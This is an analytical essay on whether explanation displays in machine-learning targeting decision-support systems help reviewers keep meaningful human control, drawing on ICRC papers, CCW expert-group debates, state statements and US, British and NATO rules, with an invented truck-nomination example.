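# Whether explanation displays can satisfy meaningful human control over targeting

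## Human control over targeting and what an explanation display shows

Armed forces use software to search drone video, radar and intercepted signals for possible targets. Much of this software now relies on machine learning, in which engineers train a program on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Some of it shows the operator reasons for its recommendations. Governments, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and researchers disagree about whether showing these reasons helps humans keep control over decisions to use lethal force.

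In an invented example, a system that analyses drone video marks a covered truck on a rural road as a military target. The screen shows a confidence of 91%, a heat map that is brightest over the cargo bed, and three reasons: the truck's outline matches a type of army transport, it stopped an hour ago at a suspected ammunition store, and it is driving close behind two vehicles that the system has already classed as military. A recommendation to treat a particular person or object as a target is called a nomination. An officer, the reviewer, must accept or reject it, and if she accepts, an attack will probably follow. The heat map and the reasons form an explanation display. The disagreement is over whether they enable her to decide for herself or mainly make it easier for her to agree.

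### From sensor data to attack

Other people shaped the nomination before the reviewer saw it. Engineers chose the software's training images, and they or their customer set the confidence level at which a detection becomes a nomination. A commander decided to use the system in this area, against these types of target and over this period. Then the drone's camera recorded the road, and the software picked out the truck, compared it with the patterns from its training and combined the result with other data, such as the stop at the store. The reviewer comes in only after these steps. If she accepts the nomination, staff choose a weapon and estimate who else the explosion would hurt, a commander authorises the attack, and someone can usually call it off until the weapon is on its way. The order and the division of labour vary between forces.

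Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* groups these openings for human judgment into design, command and operation, and argues that operators in some ways have the least control. They tire, they face too much information, and the machine may work faster than they can follow. A commander who limits the area or the types of target can achieve more than an operator who intervenes at the last minute. That argument concerns autonomous weapons, and the truck's reviewer has more power than those operators because nothing happens without her acceptance. But she cannot undo earlier choices, for example if the engineers trained the software on very few farm trucks.

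International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, places duties on the people in this chain. The rule of distinction requires them to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians, which includes checking the target and calling off the attack if it proves unlawful.

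### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The system in the example is a decision-support system. It analyses data and recommends targets, and a person decides. Puscas (2022) discusses similar software in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The software detects a target by machine learning and presents it to an operator, who then chooses whether to engage. Puscas does not consider such software an autonomous weapon in itself, although some of its functions are autonomous.

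A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) also carries out the attack. Governments discuss such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon and now has 128 states parties. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the members could not agree in November 2026 on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

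The *Rolling text* (2025) from the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS gives a draft definition of a LAWS as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon counts as a LAWS even if an operator set the parameters of the target beforehand. The truck's reviewer intervenes before every attack, so she works outside the draft's scope.

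Weapons close to the definition have existed for years. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a briefing paper by the British non-governmental organisation Article 36, describes sensor-fused munitions such as the SMArt 155. A commander positions the search area shortly before launch. The munition then scans that area for an object that fits a stored profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and strikes the first match. A tractor, a lorry or a school bus might also match. The commander therefore exercises control through the profile, the size and location of the search area, and the short time the weapon operates alone.

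The truck's reviewer needs to understand one object during a review, while the commander who launches a LAWS needs to understand in advance everything in the area that the sensors might identify as a target. A heat map that appeared at the moment of detection would not help that commander if there were no time to act on it. For such weapons, explanations can help during testing, training and mission planning, when, as Puscas argues, operators must develop a sound understanding of how the system behaves and how it may change over time.

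That timing matters because a target's legal status can change. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus, which can be a military objective while it carries soldiers and becomes a civilian object again when it returns to ordinary service. For this reason the ICRC wants states to use autonomous weapons only against things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The invented truck's status can change in the same way. If its driver has unloaded the ammunition and gone back to carrying grain, its outline is the same as before. A reviewer with live video may notice the change, but a commander who has already launched a LAWS had to foresee it.

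### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Article 36 (2016) says it coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Its *Killer Robots* (2013), an early statement, responded to British policy. A defence minister had promised Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. Yet in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as a small technical step, and as legal if the system properly assessed the principles of IHL. Article 36 replied that "human control" meant little unless it was specified further, since someone always sets some parameters of a mission.

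It proposed three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information, a person must start the attack by a positive action, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result. The information it listed was the context of the target area, why any specific object had been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission, and the effects of the weapon. The concept therefore included a demand for reasons from the beginning. The truck's display shows why an object was suggested, but gives little of the other three kinds of information.

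Later in 2013 Article 36 added what control is not: a person who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on, with no other information, does not exercise it. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, made this one of two premises. The other was that most people reject a machine that applies force under no human control at all. From these they derived four elements:

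- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use;
- timely human action, with the possibility of timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

For Roff and Moyes, transparency means that an operator can question the system about the goals and reasoning behind its actions, through an interface made for the practical user and "not for an ideal user in a lab". They did not think transparency was enough, because control also depends on knowing the situation in which the technology will operate, and overconfidence in a system can distort its user's judgment. The truck's reviewer has more information than an operator who presses a fire button when a light comes on, but less than Roff and Moyes call for. The dispute is about how much more she has than that operator.

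The phrase spread quickly. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*, five European states, including Germany, Austria and Norway, firmly supported requiring human control over each individual attack at the CCW's first meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. But many users of the phrase left out the reference to individual attacks. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* pointed out that control might then refer to a weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. A commander who can switch the system off has some control over it, but control over the individual attack requires someone to judge the particular truck, where it is, at the time of the attack.

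The GGE on LAWS's Geneva drafts of 2025 and 2026 use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is meant to ensure that the use and effects of LAWS comply with international law. According to a United Nations transcript of the talks, Turkey said that such references neither set legal standards beyond IHL nor require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) opposed the removal of the word "explainable" from an earlier version. The ICRC kept the older phrase in the full title of its 18 November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), which calls on states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

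### Two conditions for control

Diplomats could agree on the phrase "meaningful human control" partly because nobody had settled what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it using the philosophy of moral responsibility, and they state two necessary conditions.

The tracking condition is that a system must respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between a person and the effect. Part of the test is whether the output would have been different if, for example, children had been sitting in the back of the truck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with a program that sorted photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background,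 so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A heat map might expose that kind of error. If the colours lay over the road instead of the truck, the reviewer would have good reason to doubt the output.

The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who properly understands it. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. If the programmers know the truck classifier's weaknesses but regard its use as the army's business, while the officers accept responsibility but overrate the classifier, nobody satisfies the condition.

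Neither condition requires the reviewer to be the person who has the understanding. A commander or a designer may have it instead, so the quality of a display does not by itself establish whether control is present. Control also does not guarantee lawful conduct, because a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can meet both conditions. The account is influential among philosophers, but the concept remains vague and contested in law, as *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes.

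### Kinds of explanation display

Designers have several ways of presenting reasons, and often combine them on one screen. The third column continues the invented case.

| Kind of display | What it shows | For the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | How strongly the output favours one answer | 91% for "military vehicle" |
| Heat map | The parts of an image that most affected the output | Bright colours over the cargo bed |
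| List of factors | The inputs that counted for or against the output, sometimes with weights | Outline, stop at the store, nearby vehicles |
| Similar past cases | Earlier examples that resemble the present one | Four trucks that analysts had judged to be army transports |
| Counterfactual | A change in the input that would have altered the output | Without the stop at the store, no nomination |
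| Written rationale | Reasons in full sentences, in some systems from a language model | A paragraph that joins the three reasons into a case for attack |

Most such screens show a confidence score, but the score doesn't explain the system's output. Puscas asks what an operator should do with an 87% probability that something is a legitimate target: whether 87% is enough to attack, what the other 13% means, and whether the screen should show certainty or uncertainty. The truck's 91% score raises the same problem. If the scores match the system's real record, about nine in every hundred nominations with this score are wrong, and the reviewer can't tell from the score whether the truck is one of them. If the scores don't match the record, the reviewer can't even infer that error rate.

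The other displays do offer reasons. A heat map shows where in the picture the evidence lay, but the reviewer has to work out what was significant about that spot. A list of factors can include things outside the picture, such as the stop at the store. One common method produces the list by altering the input slightly and recording how the output changes. With past cases, the reviewer makes the comparison herself. A written rationale is the easiest to read, but it can also be the most convincing when it is wrong. An explanation is faithful only if it reports what actually drove the output. The paragraph about the truck could be fluent and accurate in every statement even if the classifier had reacted to the colour of the tarpaulin.

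### Overtrust, overreliance and automation bias

Suppose the truck belongs to a farm cooperative and is carrying flour. The reviewer can make different kinds of mistakes that people often confuse with one another.

Overtrust is an attitude, the belief that a system is more reliable than it is. If she thinks it errs once in a hundred nominations, but in this region it errs twenty times, she overtrusts it, whatever she does about the truck. Overreliance is behaviour, the act of accepting wrong advice. She overrelies if she accepts this nomination. Automation bias is a tendency to favour the machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgment. She shows this bias if she sees people unloading sacks of flour on the live video and still gives more weight to the 91%.

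Overtrust and overreliance can occur separately. A reviewer with forty nominations waiting and ten minutes left may doubt the system but accept its nominations anyway, which is overreliance without overtrust. Another may overtrust the system and do no harm that day because the nominations happen to be right. Rejecting everything is no solution, since appropriate reliance means accepting good advice as well as refusing bad advice. Puscas therefore treats too little trust as a fault, as well as too much, and writes of calibrating trust to what the system can do.

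Writers on human control do not always distinguish trust from overreliance. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, for example, describes automation bias as too much trust in the system, which leads to complacency. The difference matters because a questionnaire can measure trust, but detecting overreliance requires a trial in which some of the system's advice is wrong.

In real accidents, these faults occur alongside others. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger aircraft, after mistaking it for a fighter. Puscas attributes the error partly to an overcomplicated display that made the airliner seem to be descending towards the ship, and partly to overtrust in the ship's Aegis combat system. A clearer display would have addressed the first cause but perhaps not the second. The GGE on LAWS's draft contains a remedy for each: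 states should provide understandable interfaces and take measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias. It has no provision for cases where a more understandable interface also makes users less inclined to question the machine.

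## The view that human control requires explainable systems

Many governments and campaigners, along with the ICRC, hold that a person cannot control a weapon whose behaviour she cannot understand. They want new rules on autonomous weapons to require explainability, the degree to which people can give reasons for a system's output that a stated audience can understand. In September 2026 the GGE on LAWS discussed a draft under which states should ensure that the weapons identify, select and engage targets predictably and reliably, and that their functioning and effects are predictable, explainable and traceable. A system is traceable if people can reconstruct afterwards which data, model version and steps produced an output. The word "explainable" was later removed from the text, but its defenders had already given detailed reasons for it.

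### Pakistan's argument

Pakistan made the fullest case, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a speech-recognition transcript of a morning meeting. The United Nations published another for the afternoon. Pakistan's delegate tied each term to a duty found elsewhere in the draft:

1. Before people use the weapon, they must determine from its anticipated effects that the use will comply with IHL.
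2. They can do this only if they can anticipate how the system will behave, which is predictability.
3. Their judgement means something only if the system then behaves that way consistently, which is reliability.
4. After the weapon has operated, states must hold individuals accountable and investigate possible violations.
5. They can do neither unless the system has traceability and explainability built in.
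6. Each of the four terms therefore has its own purpose, and the text needs them all.

Pakistan called the terms the "load-bearing connection" between human judgement and accountability. The argument's main strength is that it starts from duties instead of technology. If a state agrees that people must judge an attack in advance and answer for it later, it has to explain how they could do so with a system whose behaviour nobody can predict or reconstruct.

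The chair of the talks used the argument the same morning. Turkey had said that the law was unsettled on which individual is responsible, and on what factual basis, when a weapon engages a target without human intervention. The chair replied that this difficulty was why the draft contained such terms. Bangladesh said that if nobody can attribute unlawful conduct to a person, accountability weakens and the rule gradually loses authority.

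However, traceability and accountability are less closely connected than step 5 suggests. The United Kingdom pointed out that engineers use "traceable" to mean that a system's data and decision logic can be reconstructed, and generally not that a weapon can be traced back to an accountable person. Suppose an army builds the truck classifier into an autonomous weapon, which then destroys a farm cooperative's flour truck. A complete log would show the images and the model version, but investigators would still have to determine whether the fault lay with the engineers, who had trained the software on very few farm trucks, or with the commander, who used it in farming country. Without the log, they might never be able to consider that question.

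Brazil divided the terms as Pakistan did. It derived predictability and reliability from the duty to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects. It wanted explainability and traceability for accountability, so in both countries' arguments explainability matters mainly after the attack.

### The ICRC on autonomous weapons

The ICRC wants explainability before the attack as well. At the same meeting, it supported Pakistan and called the four terms "bridging concepts" for complying with IHL, partly because they help users anticipate and limit a weapon's effects.

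The legal argument for this view, in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), starts from the commander's need to foresee what could trigger an autonomous weapon. She has to judge, when the weapon is activated, whether every strike that might follow would be lawful.

The ICRC derives two prohibitions from this, one of which concerns design. Customary law already bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that users cannot direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as IHL requires. The ICRC includes any autonomous weapon that prevents its user from understanding, predicting or explaining its output, because using it would amount to "blind firing". This opacity may hinder lawyers reviewing the weapon, soldiers using it, or both. It is more serious if machine learning can change how the weapon functions during an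 attack. In a later factsheet, the ICRC (2026) was slightly more cautious, writing that such opacity "potentially" makes a weapon indiscriminate by nature.

The other prohibition covers use, because a weapon that is lawful in general can still be too opaque for a particular commander in a particular place. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the commander activates the weapon without knowing whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could trigger a strike. It therefore recommends that a treaty ban both weapons and uses whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

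By "sufficiently", the ICRC means that the user must understand the sensors, the target profile and the likely effects in the circumstances, including the risks of error, tampering and enemy deception. It does not ask for a complete account of the software. The ICRC compares this with a precision-guided munition. A soldier needs to know whether the munition steers by GPS or by laser, because false GPS signals can mislead one and smoke can defeat the other. She does not need to know why the guidance computer makes each course correction. The comparison supports requiring users to know what a system depends on and what can defeat it, which they can learn before the operation.

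The ICRC's reasoning has a gap, because an opaque system can still be predictable. Trials might establish that a classifier mistakes a farm truck for an army transport once in five hundred cases, although nobody knows why. A commander could then estimate the risk without any explanation. The ICRC's work on decision support suggests a reply. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that armies constantly change their behaviour to surprise each other, so a system's training data may soon stop representing the battlefield. Trial results could become outdated in the same way. If the enemy starts to move ammunition in milk tankers, the old error rate is of little use. Knowing that the classifier relies on the outline of the cargo bed would let a commander foresee that it will miss the tankers, which the error rate alone would not. This seems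 to me the best reason to want explanations before an attack, and it applies to people who test and deploy systems at least as much as to those who operate them.

Explainability is also only one of the ICRC's conditions. In a working paper for the session that opened on 31 August, the ICRC (2026) urged states to keep every element of the draft and use it as the basis for a binding treaty. It also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. A hypothetical case shows why it wants more than explainability. A weapon that fires at anyone carrying a rifle is easy to explain, and its commander may understand it perfectly, but she still cannot know when she activates it whether the next man with a rifle will be trying to surrender.

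### Further reasons from states and campaigners

Ireland called IHL "a floor, not a ceiling" and pointed to the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which contains technical design requirements that general IHL does not. On this reasoning, states may add explainability to the law even if no current rule requires it. Because Ireland did not rely on existing law, the objection that explainability is not a term of IHL is weaker against its case than against Pakistan's or Brazil's. However, Ireland's reasoning does not explain why states should add this requirement rather than another.

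Italy reasoned that if the people who develop and use a system understand how it reaches an outcome, they can look for bias and correct it. In the truck case, the engineers may have collected their images in a region where only the army drove covered trucks. An explanation that highlights the cover could reveal the problem before anyone uses the software elsewhere.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, treats understanding as part of meaningful human control itself. It says users must have an adequate functional understanding of a system and must limit its operation and effects. Mexico likewise said that the terms provide an understandable basis for meaningful human control and accountability. Peru wanted people to fully understand the systems' capabilities and limitations, a higher standard than the ICRC's "sufficiently". Spain called the terms cornerstones of compliance with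 IHL but did not explain how they support it.

Ukraine defended predictability and reliability as common sense, since any responsible user or commander would want them, but did not mention explainability or traceability in that defence. Norway wanted to keep all the terms. It conceded that states might not yet have an exhaustive common understanding of them, but thought them clear enough to start from. They had left open who should receive the explanation.

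### The ICRC on decision-support systems

The ICRC's legal paper expressly excludes decision-support systems such as the one the truck's reviewer uses. In the post *Algorithms of war*, ICRC advisers Stewart and Hinds (2023) observed that these systems had received less attention in debate about military AI. The ICRC's 2025 submission to the Secretary-General discusses them at length.

The ICRC does not oppose using software to support targeting decisions. In its submission, it accepts that careful use may help people analyse more information faster, and it suggests using software to track the presence of civilians or recognise protective emblems. But it holds that a person must determine whether an attack is lawful, and that software may only support that determination.

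The main worry is that users will stop judging for themselves. According to *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024), on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, machine learning makes wrong outputs harder to spot because users find it harder to understand how a system arrived at them. Automation bias adds to the problem, especially when people have little time to check or challenge an output. In its submission, the ICRC calls the possible result a "rubber stamp", a person who launches an attack solely on the system's output. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists overreliance on decision-support systems as a risk, along with the systems' unreliability and unpredictability.

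Armed forces often buy such software for its speed, but the ICRC also regards speed as a danger, since faster operations increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation. It advises armed forces to preserve "tactical patience", which may mean slowing down at certain points so that people have time to deliberate.

The submission ends with sixteen preliminary recommendations, several of which bear directly on the reviewer's work. She must assess information from all reasonably available sources and must not treat the system's output as the sole basis for a legal judgement. Her armed force should train her in how the system produces outputs, where it fails and how automation bias might affect her. It should use the system only for tasks and settings in which people have rigorously tested and reviewed it. After operations, users should examine how reliable the outputs were and how people responded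 to them, and there should be a way to suspend the system until developers fix any fault.

The ICRC says developers should design interfaces that present information coherently, without overwhelming users, and that allow users to challenge the output. To do this, developers should maximise explainability, including of the causal link between inputs and outputs, the weight given to each dataset and how current the data are. The ICRC uses "should" for the explainable interface but "must" for checking other sources.

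Others share its concerns but describe problems that such an interface would not fix. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) identifies opacity and automation bias as problems, along with the use of statistical inference in place of the qualitative judgements that IHL demands. Even a faithful explanation of the truck's 91% score would only explain a statistic, not supply that judgement. Geairon (2026), in *Deciding under algorithms*, argues that decision-support systems leave the rules on attack unchanged but shape what decision-makers can anticipate, compare and justify, and that gaps in the data add to the risk. If the system has no data on the cooperative's flour deliveries, its list of reasons for the nomination will not include them.

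### Who needs an explanation, and when

Pakistan and the ICRC give good reasons why someone must understand a targeting system at some point, but those reasons do not establish that the reviewer needs an explanation display when she decides about the truck. Different people need explanations at different times, and a form of explanation that suits one person may be useless to another.

| Person | When | What they need to find out |
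|---|---|---|
| Designer | Development and testing | Whether the classifier responds to the truck or to something incidental, such as the road |
| Lawyer | Legal review, before the force adopts or modifies the system | Whether people can use it lawfully in the expected conditions, given its errors and their own tendency to overrely on it |
| Commander | Before an operation | Which vehicles in this area might produce false nominations, and how the enemy could deceive the software |
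| Reviewer | At each nomination | What evidence supports this nomination, how old it is and what might contradict it |
| Investigator | After an attack | Which data and model version produced the nomination, what the screen showed and what the reviewer did |

Pakistan's argument for explainability ultimately concerns the investigator, who needs records that a force can keep without showing the reviewer anything. Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security suggested that the draft express the substance of each of the four terms where it applies, and that states keep operational logs sufficient to review how a weapon functioned. They argued that, with this addition, the text would preserve that substance even if states could not agree on the paragraph listing the terms.

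Conversely, a display that helps the reviewer does not help the investigator if the system does not save what it showed. If the explanation was not faithful, a saved display would still show what the reviewer had in front of her when she accepted the nomination, but it would mislead anyone who used it to find out why the classifier had picked the truck.

The ICRC's reasoning about autonomous weapons implies that the lawyer and the commander must understand the weapon before anyone activates it. The United Kingdom proposed a wider requirement, that outputs be explainable to those who make decisions about a system's development and use. That group could include a reviewer, but the proposal doesn't settle whether she needs reasons for every output.

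The strongest support for a display at the moment of decision is therefore the ICRC's recommendation on interfaces, which is meant to let users challenge the output. A reviewer can challenge some nominations without any explanation. If the live video shows people unloading flour, she has grounds to reject the nomination whatever the classifier reacted to. But to check a nomination against other sources, she has to know which sources the system has already used. If she confirms the truck's military role with an intelligence report that it stopped at the ammunition store, and the system drew on the same report, she has counted one piece of evidence twice. A dated list of the inputs would prevent this mistake, but a heat map would not.

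The ICRC would ban an autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot sufficiently explain, yet it asks developers of decision-support systems only to maximise explainability. Another reason for this difference may be that a person using decision support can still check the output against other evidence before anyone uses force. She is less able to do so when she has forty nominations to review in ten minutes, or when every other source feeds into the same software. She then depends on the system almost as much as a commander who activates an autonomous weapon does. An explanation might help her choose which nominations to examine first, but only if it leads her to doubt the mistaken ones, and experiments would need to test whether it does.

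## The view that trained operators need adequate understanding, not full explanation

Some states agree that people must understand a targeting system, but doubt that anyone can, or needs to, explain everything it does. They hold that each person needs enough understanding for their own role, gained from the interface, training and doctrine (an armed force's standing guidance on how to operate). France, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore and Japan supported wording of this kind in Geneva in September 2026. The US and British defence ministries had written similar ideas into their rules years earlier.

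The truck's reviewer would draw on all three sources of understanding. The interface shows her that the latest image is forty seconds old. Her training has taught her that the classifier often mistakes covered farm trucks for army transports. Her force's doctrine bars her from accepting a nomination in a farming area unless a source outside the software supports it. She does not know why the classifier gave 91%, but she knows when to distrust the number and what to do then. No single source would be enough, because training cannot tell her how old today's image is, and the image's age would mean little to her if she had never learned why it matters.

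### Why states wanted "adequately" or "sufficiently"

The disagreement in Geneva was largely about the word "adequately". An earlier draft had called for weapons that operate in an adequately predictable and reliable way. According to the United Nations transcript of the morning meeting, the chair removed the word because some delegations had complained of ambiguous terms. The new version used "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" without qualification.

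France welcomed all of these terms but wanted them qualified with "adequately" or "sufficiently", a type of qualifier it took from the group's own 2023 report. Its ambassador said that for weapons using machine learning, total explainability "may not always be possible or necessary". It may sometimes be impossible because engineers often cannot fully explain why a large neural network produced an output, and sometimes unnecessary because people may be able to use a system well without a full explanation. France did not give examples of either.

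Turkey developed the first claim, saying that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for learning systems. It added that the text, read literally, might seem to demand a guarantee nobody could give for any complex system, even one that humans operate. Norway thought the qualifier unnecessary because nobody reading the text in good faith would take it to require certainty, but would consider it if it eased others' concerns.

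Australia explained best what "adequate" would mean. In the United Nations transcript of the afternoon meeting, its delegate says a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment and to ensure that the weapon's functioning and effects comply with IHL. By this standard, a short explanation can be better than a complete one. If the reviewer learns that the classifier relies on the truck's outline, she can work out that a farm truck of the same shape would probably get a similar score. A printout of every number in the network would be more complete but would not help her. Australia also wanted testers to use realistic simulations, partly to inform human judgment. It had told the Geneva group in 2019 that it controls weapons in layers, from legal review and design through training to evaluation after use.

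The United Kingdom proposed that outputs be explainable to those who decide on development and use, and asked to qualify "predictable" with "sufficiently". It also wanted everyone in the chain of command and control, especially the people operating the weapons, to receive training, guidance and instructions. Under these proposals, an operator would receive training, but would receive explanations only if she counted as someone who decides on use.

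Singapore supported the qualifier because several delegations, such as the United Arab Emirates, kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability the text required. The qualifier does not settle that question, because it implies a standard below perfection without specifying how far below. The chair had removed it for this kind of vagueness. Japan supported the French proposal without giving reasons of its own, and said it would accept other wording if the substance stayed the same.

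India and Israel were willing to qualify predictability with "adequate" or "sufficiently", but they opposed the words "explainable" and "traceable". Utrecht University came closer to the French and Australian view, arguing that the draft already covered explainability where it asked that people understand a weapon's expected use, anticipated effects, capabilities and limitations. A person could understand all of these without knowing the reason for any particular output.

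### Altimeters, radar and bombs

The best argument for this view is that armed forces already rely on equipment that its users cannot fully explain. A pilot can fly safely by a barometric altimeter without being able to describe its mechanism. She does need to know that it estimates height from air pressure, that it reads wrong if she sets the wrong reference pressure, and that ice over the pressure port can make the reading stick. A radar operator can likewise do without the mathematics used to filter the signals, but needs to know that hills hide aircraft and that rain or jamming can cause false returns.

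Just Security's essay on embedded judgment applies the argument to commanders. Nobody expects them to understand the physics of bullets or bombs in depth, and specialists can supply technical knowledge when commanders need it. But commanders must thoroughly understand each system's risks, because they decide where to use it and how to monitor and maintain it. The essay concedes that commanders rarely know completely how a system will perform, and that no testing can predict every outcome against an enemy who adapts.

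The ICRC makes much the same point in its comparison with precision-guided munitions, and it too asks only for "sufficient" understanding. The two positions differ mainly in their legal consequences. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that don't meet that standard, whereas the paragraph that France and the others wanted to qualify was only a recommendation.

Understanding the classifier beforehand also saves time. With forty nominations to review in ten minutes, the reviewer has fifteen seconds for each. Reading an explanation would take some of that time. If she already knows which kinds of truck confuse the classifier, she can spend that time on the live video instead.

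But a classifier differs from an altimeter in ways that weaken the comparison. An altimeter fails in a few ways that engineers know and pilots can memorise, and a second instrument can often reveal the fault. A classifier can fail for reasons nobody has listed and still show a score of 91%. Its error rate may also change from one district to the next because farmers cover their trucks differently. Training can teach operators only about the weaknesses that testers have already found. An altimeter also gives the pilot one fact to use in her decision, while a classifier's nomination proposes the decision itself.

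### What the ministries' rules require

The most detailed national rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected. It incorporates five ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020. The British Ministry of Defence published its own principles in a 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, and issued JSP 936, a directive on applying them, in 2024. NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021.

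| Rule | Who must understand | What they must understand | Must anyone measure whether the interface improves decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Trained operators and commanders | The division of tasks between operator and system, the system's status and controls, and the capabilities and limits of its autonomy | No, though some autonomous weapons need a demonstration that people can exercise judgment |
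| US ethical principles for AI (2020) | "Relevant personnel" | The technology, how people developed it and how to operate it | No |
| British AI policy (2022) | "Relevant individuals" | AI systems and their outputs | No |
| NATO principles (2021) | Not specified | AI applications | No, though members are to verify and validate the applications |

The American directive requires designers to enable commanders and operators to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define "appropriate". The US government told the Geneva group in 2018 that the term was deliberately flexible, because the right level could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

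The directive requires the interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators" so that they can make informed decisions about engaging targets. It gives the example of clearly indicating which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. These requirements concern how to operate the system. A screen could meet them by showing the truck, the state of the camera and a clearly labelled button for accepting the nomination, without giving any reason for the nomination.

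A different clause requires designers to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". "Explainable by" means that personnel must be able to explain the technology, which an engineer with good documentation might do months before an operation. The clause does not require the weapon to give its operator reasons, and the directive does not specify who the relevant personnel are. Appropriate design also depends on the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, so designers of a more dangerous weapon have to do more.

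The directive is more demanding about training. The armed services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgment. They must also periodically review their training and doctrine to make sure operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. An army that sent reviewers into farming country without telling them about the classifier's trouble with farm trucks would struggle to meet this duty, however good its displays were.

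The British principle goes further in one respect, because it covers outputs as well as systems. Relevant individuals must appropriately understand both, and designers must build in the means for them to do so. A nomination is an output, so the principle could support an explanation display for the truck's reviewer. The policy also allows for machine-learning systems that may be difficult to explain fully, in which case people should be able to audit the system or its outputs to a level that satisfies those who are formally responsible. This closely matches the middle position, but a commander who overtrusts the system may be satisfied by too weak an audit.

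NATO's principle of explainability and traceability calls for applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent". It does not specify who must be able to understand them, so one member could apply it to reviewers and another only to engineers and auditors.

### Testing whether the interface works

Just before the armed services put certain autonomous weapons into use, the Department of Defense directive requires three senior officials to verify that the system's capabilities, interfaces, doctrine, tactics and training "have been demonstrated to allow" commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment. This is the directive's closest equivalent to a test of the interface. It covers interface, doctrine and training together, as supporters of the middle position recommend, and requires evidence rather than a designer's assurance.

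However, showing that operators can exercise judgment does not show that the interface improves it. Suppose an army demonstrates its system in an exercise where every nomination is correct. Reviewers understand the screen, consult the live video and accept the targets. Officials might reasonably conclude that the system allows for human judgment, but nobody would have learned whether these reviewers would reject an incorrect nomination, such as the flour truck.

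The review also does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons or to some defensive systems that an operator supervises, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need. A weapon that fires only after someone accepts a nominated target would normally count as semi-autonomous. The strongest requirement for evidence about human judgment therefore does not cover the weapons that depend most on a reviewer's judgment.

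Semi-autonomous weapons must still go through realistic testing. The directive's definition of failure includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, which gives testers a reason to examine the interface. Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but the directive does not quantify those levels. It requires officials to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability and to write testable requirements for the ethical principles. They could include a measure of how well reviewers detect errors, but the directive does not require this.

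### Software outside the weapon

The directive may not apply to the truck's software, because it covers only weapon systems. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does include functions such as cuing potential targets to an operator and ranking selected ones. If the classifier is part of the armed drone that will fire, the rules on interfaces apply. If it runs on a computer at headquarters and staff pass the nominations to an artillery unit, the department could classify it as ordinary software, even though the reviewer would have the same decision to make.

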